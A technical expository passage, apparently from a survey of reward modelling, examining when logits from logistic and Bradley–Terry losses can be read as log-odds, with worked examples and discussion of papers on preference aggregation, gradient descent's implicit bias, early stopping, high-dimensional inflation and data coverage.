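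A Borda count can rank one response above another that a majority prefers. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses $A, B, C$, while 30% rank them $B, C, A$ and 10% rank them $C, B, A$. Then $A$ beats each rival with probability 0.6, for 1.2 expected wins, while $B$ beats $A$ with probability 0.4 and $C$ with probability 0.9, for 1.3. The best-fitting rewards put $B$ about 0.15 above $A$, which predicts that $A$ beats $B$ 46% of the time instead of 60%. The predicted log-odds have the wrong sign, even with infinite data and no optimisation error. The fit favours $B$, a compromise that no annotator ranks last, over $A$, which 60% rank first and 40% rank last.

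The rewards also don't measure average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises utility by 1.2 units on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons against leaving it out, so its log-odds are $-1.39$. The rewards do rank responses by average utility if hidden context, such as a user's income, adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. Without such an assumption, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any algorithm that uses only comparisons, however many, will rank average utilities wrongly for some population.

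Their experiment used a public dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks (prompts designed to elicit harmful answers) and measured how often the model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness half, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness half, and 25.1% after training on both. They also trained models that output a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. In one version, ranking responses by a very low quantile of that distribution cut the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The distribution therefore contained useful information that a single score discards.

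An AI judge can add another mismatch even if it is calibrated. Suppose the judge gives $A$ a 0.7 probability of being preferred in two equally common kinds of pair. In the first, $A$ is more accurate, and humans prefer it with probability 0.9. In the second, $A$ is merely longer, and humans prefer it with probability 0.5. Humans prefer $A$ in 70% of these pairs overall, so the judge is perfectly calibrated on them. But a reward model fitted to its judgements would learn a reward difference of 0.85 for both accuracy and length, while human preferences imply 2.20 for accuracy and 0 for length.

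Du and colleagues express this bias as the average product of the judge's error and the difference in features between the two responses. Calibration constrains the average error at each stated probability, but this product can still have a nonzero average. Even if the errors cancel on the data used for calibration, they may stop cancelling when developers select particular pairs for the judge to label. Du and colleagues propose estimating the human reward and the judge's deviation jointly, using some human labels to separate the two and choosing pairs that help separate them.

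They tested this on archived chatbot comparisons with 17 AI judges. Their method reduced policy regret by 29.1% relative to a matched design that ignored the judge's deviation when choosing pairs. They measured regret against a reward function fitted to other human preferences, so it is a proxy. On held-out human choices, cross-entropy improved only from 0.6705 to 0.6699 nats.

### The case for caring only about order

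Sun and colleagues ask why the Bradley–Terry model should work for reward modelling. It is classically used to rank players who meet often. For example, one chatbot leaderboard they cite compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. Even if the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold, estimating $N$ separate scores takes on the order of $N\ln N$ random comparisons. A reward model therefore has to share information between responses, so Sun and colleagues treat the reward as a smooth function of an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that represents the prompt and response.

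They prove that a neural network fitted to $n$ comparisons approaches the true preference probabilities at a rate governed by

$$\phi_n \propto n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)k}{(1+\alpha)k+d}}$$

Here $k$ measures the smoothness of the true reward, and $\alpha$ is larger when nearly certain preferences are rarer. The excess risk is at most a constant times $\phi_n L\ln^2 n$, where $L$ is the network's depth. This risk is a KL divergence with a capped log-ratio, because the uncapped divergence can be infinite. The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true, that the reward depends only on the embedding, and that training gets close to the lowest loss the network can reach.

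The theorem shows that sparse comparisons are no obstacle in principle, but its rate is a very weak guarantee for real data. If $k=2$, $\alpha=1$ and we ignore the logarithms, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons with a 10-dimensional embedding, and more than $10^{75}$ times as many with 1,000 dimensions. Real preferences may vary along far fewer directions than the embedding has, which would help, but the theorem does not assume this.

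A corollary converts an error in the preference probability $p$ into an error in the reward difference by dividing it by $p(1-p)$. A small error is multiplied by 4 when $p = 0.5$ and by about 101 when $p = 0.99$. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses with fairly similar rewards.

But they mainly argue that the size of the difference does not matter. A developer who uses the reward to find the best response needs only the right order, which any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves. They point out that engineers use neural classifiers for their accuracy even though the classifiers are often overconfident. They support this argument with a proposition that bounds how often a model orders pairs correctly, given how often it agrees with noisy annotators.

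The bound guarantees the right order for even half of all pairs only if the model agrees with annotators on at least 98.4% of comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another so often that no model could match a labeller on more than about 84% of comparisons. The proposition therefore guarantees nothing for human data of this kind, and evidence that the model orders pairs correctly has to come from the experiments.

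Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative to Bradley–Terry. They split each pair, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, train the classifier on the individual responses, and use its logit as the reward. By the argument for single labels, the ideal logit is the log-odds that the response beats an opponent drawn from the training distribution. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, this score is the log-odds of a definite event, although the event depends on the opponents.

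With unlimited data and independently drawn opponents, both methods rank responses in the same order, by average probability of winning, but they space the scores differently. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are good, half are bad, and a good one beats a bad one with probability 0.9. The Bradley–Terry gap between good and bad responses is 2.20. Against random opponents, good responses win 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, so the classifier's gap is 1.69.

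Both methods would ideally rank responses in the same order, so the experiments mainly compare how well they work with limited data and imperfect models. Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 configurations with six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model replaced the human annotators and supplied the rewards treated as true. The researchers trained small networks on embeddings with each method's loss, along with a classifier built from decision trees, and used each trained model to pick the best of 500 responses.

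The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley–Terry model. Their performance also dropped less when labels were noisy, and at a moderate noise level they stayed ahead at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but it lost at higher noise levels even though the simulated annotators made errors exactly as it describes. These experiments could not have detected harm from a distorted scale, because the simulation contained no disagreement between groups of annotators and picking the best of 500 responses depends only on their order.

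Comparing responses to different prompts improved the results. The gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, a case where same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model. This conflicts with the advice to compare similar responses, because close pairs keep the conversion from probability to reward stable but their labels are nearly random. Cross-prompt comparisons also remove the free offset $c(s)$, leaving one constant for the whole dataset. It is less clear what such comparisons would mean to a human, who would have to say whether a poem is better than a tax calculation. And if the simulated annotator had learned only from same-prompt pairs, its offsets between prompts were arbitrary.

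### Rewards as log densities

The argument from order does not extend to the KL-penalised objective, which depends on the size of the reward differences. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, give those differences a direct interpretation. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over responses and chooses between two of them in proportion to their probabilities:

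$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(A)+p^*(B)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $r = \ln p^*$. If every pair has some chance of appearing in the data, the expected loss is lowest when $r(A) = \ln p^*(A)$ plus a constant. If $A$'s reward is then 2.20 higher than $B$'s, $A$ is about nine times as probable as $B$ under the annotator's distribution. If the constant is chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1, each score is a log probability rather than log-odds. In a one-dimensional simulation with 32,768 comparisons, a small network closely recovered a two-peaked $p^*$.

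Comparisons reveal only reward differences, and how those differences translate into a distribution depends on how the annotator chooses, so the comparisons alone do not establish this reading. Dumoulin and colleagues show that the simple rule behaves oddly for text, because long sentences have low probability simply due to their length. Their simulated annotator was a language model trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the simple rule, it preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 in 97% of pairs, although it would almost never write a short sentence itself. When they normalised log probabilities by length, the figure fell to 5%. They also prove that training recovers $p^*$ for a family of such rules, provided that the developer assumes the rule the annotator follows.

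Pooling annotators' data breaks the interpretation even when each annotator follows the assumed rule. In another simulation, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the data do not record who made each choice. A model fitted as if there were a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them wants. Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern in text when they pooled data from one simulated annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones. The trained language model produced many medium-length sentences. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model trained the same way produced both.

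## What theory says about fitting the logit to finite data

The log-odds minimise the expected loss, but training minimises the average loss over a finite set of labels. Each input has only a few labels, and often just one, so the training set gives a poor estimate of each label probability. The logit that best fits those labels can be far from the log-odds, even if the model class contains the true log-odds function.

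### One email with many labels

Suppose $n$ readers independently label the same email and $k$ of them mark it as spam. The logit that minimises the empirical risk is the log-odds of the observed fraction, $\ln(k/(n-k))$. The fraction $k/n$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)/n}$, and near $\eta$ the log-odds change $1/(\eta(1-\eta))$ times as fast as the probability. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the estimated log-odds:

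$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\eta(1-\eta)}}$$

The factor $\eta(1-\eta)$ is the curvature of the expected loss at its minimum, so labels determine the logit least precisely where this curvature is smallest.

With $\eta = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, the fraction has a standard error of 0.01, but the log-odds have a standard error of about 1.0. When $\eta$ is close to 1, $n\eta(1-\eta)$ is roughly the expected number of readers who do not mark the email as spam, so the precision of the log-odds depends almost entirely on the number of rarer labels. Reducing the standard error of the log-odds to 0.1 takes about 10,000 labels, compared with 400 for an email with $\eta = 0.5$.

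The formula is optimistic here because it assumes that the estimate varies smoothly with the count. The true value in this example is 4.60, but with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, all 100 readers mark the email as spam and the estimate is infinite. A common remedy is to add one half to both counts, which makes the estimate $\ln\bigl((k+\tfrac12)/(n-k+\tfrac12)\bigr)$.

| Readers who do not mark it as spam | Probability | Estimate | Estimate with half counts |
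|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | infinite | 5.30 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 4.60 | 4.19 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 3.89 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 3.48 | 3.33 |

With the half counts, the estimate is always finite and averages 4.43. Adding them is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood by $\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$, the Jeffreys prior, which penalizes extreme probabilities. But when all 100 labels agree, the estimate is 5.30, a value that comes from the sample size and the choice of one half. An email with $\eta = 0.9999$ has log-odds of 9.21, yet labels from 100 readers would almost always produce the same estimate of 5.30.

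### One label per email

Training sets rarely contain the same input twice. Each email has one label, so $k$ is 0 or 1 and the best-fitting logit is minus or plus infinity. Adding half counts would change these to $-1.10$ and $1.10$ for every email, whatever its label probability. All the information about $\eta(x)$ must therefore come from the labels of other emails, and the model class determines how the model shares that information across emails.

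If a model class is flexible enough to set the logit of each training email separately, training can always lower the empirical risk by pushing each logit further in the direction of its label. Suppose 1,000 different emails all have $\eta = 0.9$, so their true log-odds are 2.20. About 900 of the labels will be 1, and training will drive those emails' logits towards plus infinity and the other 100 or so towards minus infinity. The empirical risk falls towards zero, although the lowest possible population risk is 0.325 nats.

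Whether this happens depends on whether the data are separable, meaning that some model in the class classifies every training example correctly. If one does, scaling up its logits always lowers the loss on every example, so the empirical risk has no finite minimiser. The logits that engineers obtain then depend on how they trained the model and when they stopped.

### What gradient descent does on separable data

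Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where training goes in this case. They study a linear logit $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights, and train it by gradient descent with a small fixed step size. They prove that after $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the shortest one that gives every training example a logit of at least 1 in the direction of its label. It is also the solution that a support vector machine would find, and it separates the two classes with the widest possible margin.

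The weights grow logarithmically because of the tail of the loss. With a single training example that has $x = 1$ and label 1, the logit is just $w$. Once $w$ is large, the slope of the loss is about $-e^{-w}$, so gradient descent increases $w$ at a rate of about $e^{-w}$. The solution of $dw/dt = e^{-w}$ is $w = \ln t$ plus a vanishing correction. With many examples, those with larger logits contribute exponentially less to the gradient. The examples nearest the boundary therefore eventually determine the direction of the weights, so that direction approaches the one with the widest margin.

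For those nearest examples, the logit is $\ln t$ plus a bounded term. If we ignore that term, the logit is 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. The predicted chance of the opposite label falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, although the training data has not changed. The logits of new emails also grow in proportion, including those of emails the model misclassifies. If $\hat{w}$ misclassifies even one example in a validation set, the validation loss eventually grows like $\ln t$.

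Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the network made fewer mistakes while its validation loss more than doubled. If nearly all of the final loss comes from the misclassified images, their average loss is about 13 nats, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of two in a million. Soudry and colleagues advise engineers to use validation error to decide when to stop training, since the rising loss only reflects larger weights and the classifier may still be improving. This is sensible advice for someone who needs only the decision,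 but it makes the logit less reliable as log-odds because the weights keep growing as training continues.

The theorem covers linear logits and extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the rest of the network has stopped changing. The direction the weights approach also depends on the optimiser. In one example, Adam, a widely used optimiser, found weights that separated the data but did not approach the widest margin.

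### Stopping early

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) asked whether gradient descent passes near the true log-odds before the weights diverge. Their setting favours the log-odds reading. The features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and the true log-odds are exactly $x \cdot w^*$ for some weights $w^*$, with a finite standard deviation written $\|w^*\|_\Sigma$.

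They focus on problems with noisy labels and at least as many independent features as training examples, $n$. With that many features, for any set of labels there are weights that fit it, so the training data are separable even though the population is not.

They measure the error in the probabilities by

$$C(w) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\sigma(x \cdot w) - \eta(x))^2\bigr]$$

and call it the calibration error. This is a stricter standard than calibration as defined earlier, because $C$ is zero only if the predicted probability is right at essentially every input.

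Their first result concerns gradient descent that starts from zero weights and stops at a well-chosen step. Let $w^*_{0:k}$ keep the $k$ components of $w^*$ that contribute most to the variance of the log-odds, and let $w^*_{k:\infty}$ be the rest. If training stops at the first step where the empirical risk is no higher than that of $w^*_{0:k}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

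$$R(w_t) - R(w^*) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\ \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w^*_{0:k}\|^2\}\,\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}} + \|w^*_{k:\infty}\|_\Sigma^2$$

The first term is the error from estimating $k$ components from $n$ labels, and the second is the error from ignoring the others. Both go to zero if $k$ grows slowly with $n$, so the excess risk vanishes for every problem that meets the assumptions. Pinsker's inequality, used earlier at a single input, bounds the squared error in the probabilities by half the excess risk, so $C$ vanishes too.

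The proof relies on a bound on the size of the weights. Until the empirical risk falls to that of a comparison vector $u$, the weights stay within distance $\|u\|$ of $u$, so their norm is at most $2\|u\|$. Gradient descent therefore reaches a good fit before the weights grow enough to inflate the logits.

If $w^*$ has finite length, stopping somewhat later gives a faster rate. For features whose variances fall off as $1/i^2$, the improved bound shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as much data.

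Without early stopping, the weights diverge, and Wu and colleagues prove that the population risk then goes to infinity while $C$ stays above a positive constant that depends only on $\|w^*\|_\Sigma$. In the limit, every prediction is 0 or 1. For an email with $\eta = 0.9$, predicting 1 gives a squared error of 0.01 and predicting 0 gives 0.81, and neither error shrinks as the training set grows. The result holds for any $n$, provided there are at least as many independent features as examples.

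Rescaling the logits, including by recalibrating on held-out data, also leaves some of the damage in place. Wu and colleagues consider a class of problems with somewhat more independent features than examples, where only a few features matter. In these problems, every classifier that fits all $n$ training labels exceeds the minimum error rate by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, at a fixed confidence level. Going from a thousand examples to a million lowers that bound by a factor of only 1.4. Early-stopped gradient descent can reach a small excess error with a number of examples that grows polynomially with the accuracy required. Other researchers have proved that fitting every label can be harmless under different assumptions, and Wu and colleagues regard the two sets of results as compatible.

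The simulation has 2,000 features and 1,000 training examples. The variance of feature $i$ is $1/i^2$, and the true weights are 1 for the first 100 features and 0 for the others. The log-odds therefore have a standard deviation of about 1.28, so roughly two thirds of inputs have a label probability between 0.22 and 0.78. During gradient descent, the excess risk and excess error rate were both small around a suitable stopping point and grew once the model began to fit every training label.

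The stopping rule in the theorems compares the empirical risk with that of the true weights, or of a truncated version of them. Engineers don't know $\eta$, so they can't compute that risk. Wu and colleagues accordingly describe their result as a guarantee for optimally tuned stopping. In practice, engineers stop when held-out loss starts to rise, and the theorems don't analyse that rule.

A penalty on the squared length of the weights has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues match $t$ steps of gradient descent with a penalty of strength $1/(\text{step size} \times t)$. The two sets of weights differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths lies between 0.585 and 3.415. These bounds are loose for reading the logit as log-odds, because tripling a logit of 2.20 raises the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.999.

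### Data that no model separates

Logits can be inflated even without separability, which is the extreme case. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, consider logistic regression with normally distributed features, where $n$ and the number of features $p$ grow together in a fixed ratio. They derive a sharp threshold for $p/n$ above which the weights that minimise the empirical risk are infinite with probability approaching one. The threshold is $1/2$ if the labels are coin flips, and lower when the features predict the labels well. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of feature distributions and to other models of binary outcomes.

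Below the threshold the fitted weights are finite, but they can still be much too large. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent features, or five examples per feature, which some textbooks call reasonably safe. The true log-odds were linear in the features with a variance of 5, so about 95% of the label probabilities lay between 0.011 and 0.989. The fitted weights clustered around 1.499 times the true ones. They also varied more than the textbook formula predicts, with a standard deviation of 4.75 rather than 2.66 for a feature with no effect.

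Inflation alone would turn true log-odds of 2.20 into a logit of 3.29, raising the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.964. Summed over 800 features, the noise also adds an error with a standard deviation of about 2.1 to the logit of a new input. In this setup the true log-odds and the fitted logit are jointly normal, so the inflation factor and the standard deviation of the error determine how the model is calibrated. Among new inputs with a fitted logit of 4.60, the true log-odds average 2.19. The model predicts label 1 with probability 0.99 for these inputs, but about 85% of them have that label. Among inputs where the model predicts 0.9, about 69% have label 1.

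Sur and Candès's theory predicts the inflation from the ratio $p/n$ and the standard deviation of the true log-odds, so an analyst who can estimate that standard deviation can correct for the inflation. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that this correction is unavailable above the threshold, because the fitted weights are not finite there.

More data per feature reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that logistic regression is overconfident even when the true log-odds are linear and the examples far outnumber the parameters. This is partly because the inputs with the highest fitted logits tend to have positive errors. The effect can be small. With 100 examples per feature in the setup above, the textbook formula gives a noise of about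 0.27 in a logit, instead of 2.1.

Bai and colleagues show that the same overconfidence occurs for any symmetric activation function that is concave on its positive half, such as the sigmoid. They also construct a different activation, with a suitable loss, for which the fitted model is underconfident at some probabilities. Overconfidence therefore results from the usual choices of activation and loss, not from fitting probabilities in general.

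### Neural networks and unbounded log-odds

For neural networks, an additional difficulty is that the log-odds are unbounded if $\eta$ can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2024), in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, note that earlier analyses either excluded this case or gave very slow rates. They avoid the problem by bounding the excess risk without approximating the log-odds directly. If $\eta$ has smoothness $s$ and the input has $d$ dimensions, the excess risk of a network that minimises the empirical risk over a suitable family shrinks at the rate

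$$\left(\frac{(\ln n)^5}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d)}$$

No method can achieve a better rate in general, apart from the logarithmic factor. With $s = 1$ and $d = 10$, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data, ignoring the logarithm. If $\eta$ is instead a composition of simple functions with two inputs each, it takes 8 times as much data, regardless of the input's dimension.

This result applies only if the training loss has a minimiser, so the family of networks must either limit the size of the logits or be unable to separate the data. Because the guarantee concerns the excess risk, it controls the predicted probabilities much better than the logits of inputs whose labels are nearly certain.

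### Rare comparisons and infinite rewards

A comparison-trained reward model can have an infinite best-fitting reward even when its training set is large. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, and the dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once.

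The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the first gap. The true gap between the first and third responses is 1, but they are compared only once. The first wins with probability 0.73, which makes the best-fitting gap plus infinity, and the third wins with probability 0.27, which makes it minus infinity. If the third wins, a policy that fully optimises the fitted reward will always choose it, although its true reward is 0.

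Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of the example. For any $n$ above 500, there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the excess population risk of the best-fitting rewards is larger than any chosen number. In this problem, the rare pair has probability $1/n$. The dataset contains that pair exactly once with probability about 0.37, and the worse response wins that comparison with probability 0.27, so both happen with probability about 0.10.

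This is consistent with the standard result that the fitted rewards converge to the true ones. In that result, the frequency of each pair stays fixed as $n$ grows, so even a rare pair eventually collects thousands of comparisons. In the theorem, the pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows. The theorem's setup seems closer to language models, where more data usually means new responses. But the three-response example gives each response its own free parameter, whereas real reward models share information between responses.

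Developers often train reward models for only one pass through the data, because the InstructGPT team and others found that the test loss could rise after that. Zhu and colleagues explain why this helps. If all rewards start equal, one step of gradient descent makes each reward proportional to the response's wins minus its losses. In the example, the first and second responses would have net scores of about $+462$ and $-462$, and the third would have $+1$ or $-1$. The first response ranks highest whichever way the single comparison went. But the gaps are not log-odds, because they reflect the number of comparisons as well as the preferences. The second and third responses are equally good, yet their net scores differ by more than 460.

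The proposed alternative, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Each comparison starts with a label $y = 1$ for the outcome that occurred. In every round, the algorithm first updates the rewards by gradient descent on the current labels. It then moves each label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-b)\,y + b\,\sigma\bigl(r(A) - r(B)\bigr)$$

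The step size $b$ determines how fast the labels change. For a pair with many comparisons, the rewards quickly reach roughly the observed log-odds, before the labels have changed much. For a pair with few comparisons, the rewards change slowly, and the labels drift towards one half while the rewards are still near their starting values.

Zhu and colleagues analyse a continuous version of these updates for one pair in isolation. If the pair is compared only once, their equations imply that the reward gap $d$ settles where $d = m\,(1-\sigma(d))$, where $m$ is the speed at which the comparison moves the rewards divided by the speed at which the labels move. With $m = 0.1$ the gap is 0.05, and with $m = 10$ it is 1.63. In ordinary cross-entropy the labels never move, so the gap grows without limit.

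For a pair in which each response sometimes wins, the equations have only one fixed point, where the gap is 0 and the labels are one half. If the algorithm runs long enough, it therefore erases even well-supported preferences. The theorem guarantees a prediction close to the observed win rate only after the rewards have adjusted and before the labels have moved much. Someone therefore has to choose when to stop, as with early-stopped gradient descent.

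Zhu and colleagues first simulated their hard example with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 responses. The population loss eventually rose under ordinary training but kept falling under data smoothing until it converged. They ran this test with a single random seed.

They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the comparison labels and served as the ground truth. The trained models began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but not with data smoothing. When they optimised a small language model against each reward model, the true reward started to fall within a few thousand steps if the reward model had been trained the ordinary way, but continued to rise if it had been trained with data smoothing.

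These results are encouraging but give the explanation limited support. The neural-network experiments used $b = 0.7$, so after two updates only 9% of a label's weight remained on the original judgement. The theorem requires labels that barely change, and training with $b = 0.7$ looks more like a model learning from its own predictions. The implementation also restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after each epoch. Because the simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry model, the experiments tested label noise but not any mismatch between that model and human preferences. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such a mismatch may contribute to the failures seen in practice.

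### Error bounds that depend on coverage

When responses share parameters, the question is no longer how often each pair appears but which differences between responses the comparisons have tested. The same three researchers had studied this earlier. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear, $r = \theta^* \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of the prompt and response. They also assume the Bradley–Terry model and limits on the length of $\theta^*$ and $\phi$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $i$, and define

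$$\Sigma_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top$$

In the simplest case, they prove that the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma_D\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)} \;\leq\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because $\Sigma_D$ appears on the left, the bound weights the error in each direction by how much the comparisons varied in that direction.

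Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and length. In 99% of comparisons the responses differ by one unit of accuracy, and in 1% they differ by one unit of length. If the bound's right-hand side is 0.1, the weight on accuracy is wrong by at most about 0.1, but the weight on length could be wrong by 1. If no comparison involves a difference in length, the bound doesn't limit that weight. The model could then assign any reward gap within the assumed limits to two responses that differ by five units of length, and still predict every comparison in its training distribution accurately.

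The constant $\gamma$ is the curvature of the cross-entropy at the largest logit that the assumed limits allow for a single response. If that logit is 5, $1/\gamma$ is about 150, so the guarantee weakens quickly when the model class allows nearly certain preferences.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that poor coverage can lead to a bad policy. In their example with four responses, choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward for every sample size above one. A pessimistic rule, which subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each reward before choosing, has a loss that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the same problem. The rule only requires the comparisons to cover the features of the best response well. However, the margin is difficult to compute for a neural network. When the team later tried the rule in the simulations for iterative data smoothing,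 where nothing limited the rewards, it also overfitted.

The same analysis suggests that a developer who wants accurate reward gaps should ask judges to compare pairs whose feature differences are least covered by past comparisons. When judges rank several responses, splitting the ranking into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, still recovers the true weights as the data grow, but fitting the whole ranking at once gives estimates with lower variance in large samples.

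Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF can be understood as a form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, find that the penalty does not remove the dependence on coverage. In their bound for RLHF with this penalty, the estimation error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, multiplied by a factor for the worst-covered direction. This factor is 10 in the example of accuracy and length. If no linear function of the features can match the true reward, the bound contains a further error that stays constant as the number of comparisons grows.

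## What theory says about models that cannot represent the true log-odds

Suppose now that labels are unlimited, so training can minimise the population risk itself, but the model class does not contain the true log-odds function. The excess risk is still the expected KL divergence between the true label probability and the predicted one, so the best function in a class $\mathcal{F}$ is

$$f_{\mathcal{F}} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\eta(x)\,\|\,\sigma(f(x)))\bigr]$$

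The function in the model class with the lowest expected cross-entropy is the KL projection of the truth onto the class. As the number of labels grows, the fitted logit approaches the projection's logit rather than the true log-odds. The projection minimises the average loss over inputs, which can mean larger errors on some inputs and smaller errors on others, and its logit need not equal the true log-odds at any input.

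### Two overlapping uniforms

Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number $x$ and the two labels are equally common. Inputs with label 0 are uniform on $[-3, 1]$, and inputs with label 1 are uniform on $[-1, 3]$. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below $-1$, 0.5 between $-1$ and 1, and 1 above 1.

Logistic regression only allows logits of the form $wx + b$. By symmetry, the best $b$ is 0. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

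$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\sigma(wx) - y)\,x\bigr] = 0$$

and the solution is $w \approx 1.45$.

| $x$ | True probability | True log-odds | Fitted logit | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| 1.1 | 1 | infinite | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | infinite | 2.9 | 0.95 |

The fitted logit equals the log-odds only at $x = 0$. The model is overconfident at $x = 0.9$ and underconfident at $x = 1.1$. Its expected loss is 0.424 nats, compared with 0.347 for the true probabilities.

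The class also contains the constant prediction 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but has an expected loss of 0.693. Minimising cross-entropy therefore moves the model away from a calibrated prediction, because separating the outer inputs lowers the loss more than the errors in the middle raise it. Błasiok and colleagues use the example to dispute the common belief that logistic regression is well calibrated because it minimises a proper loss. They also find this belief in scikit-learn's user guide.

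The projection also depends on which inputs are common. If an engineer discards every input outside $[-1, 1]$, the remaining labels are coin flips and the best slope is 0. The prediction at $x = 0.9$ falls from 0.79 to 0.50, although the label probability there hasn't changed. With an unrestricted class, discarding those inputs would not change the prediction at $x = 0.9$. For a restricted reward model, a new mix of training prompts could change the logit of a response whose label probability stayed the same.

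### Three claims about a logit

People who read a logit as log-odds may be making any of three claims. The log-odds claim is that $\sigma(f(x))$ equals the probability of label 1 given the input $x$. The calibration claim is that $\sigma(f(x))$ equals the probability of label 1 given the score $f(x)$. The ordering claim is that inputs with higher logits have higher probabilities of label 1.

A model can satisfy the calibration claim and still give the wrong log-odds for every input. Suppose four kinds of email are equally common, and a filter gives one logit to the first two kinds and a different logit to the last two.

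| Email | Label probability | True log-odds | Predicted probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize announcements | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Newsletters | 0.50 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Invoices from strangers | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| Personal letters | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.3 | −0.85 |

The average label probability is 0.7 among emails with a prediction of 0.7, and 0.3 among those with a prediction of 0.3. The filter is perfectly calibrated, but no email's label probability matches its prediction. The filter also wrongly ranks newsletters above invoices.

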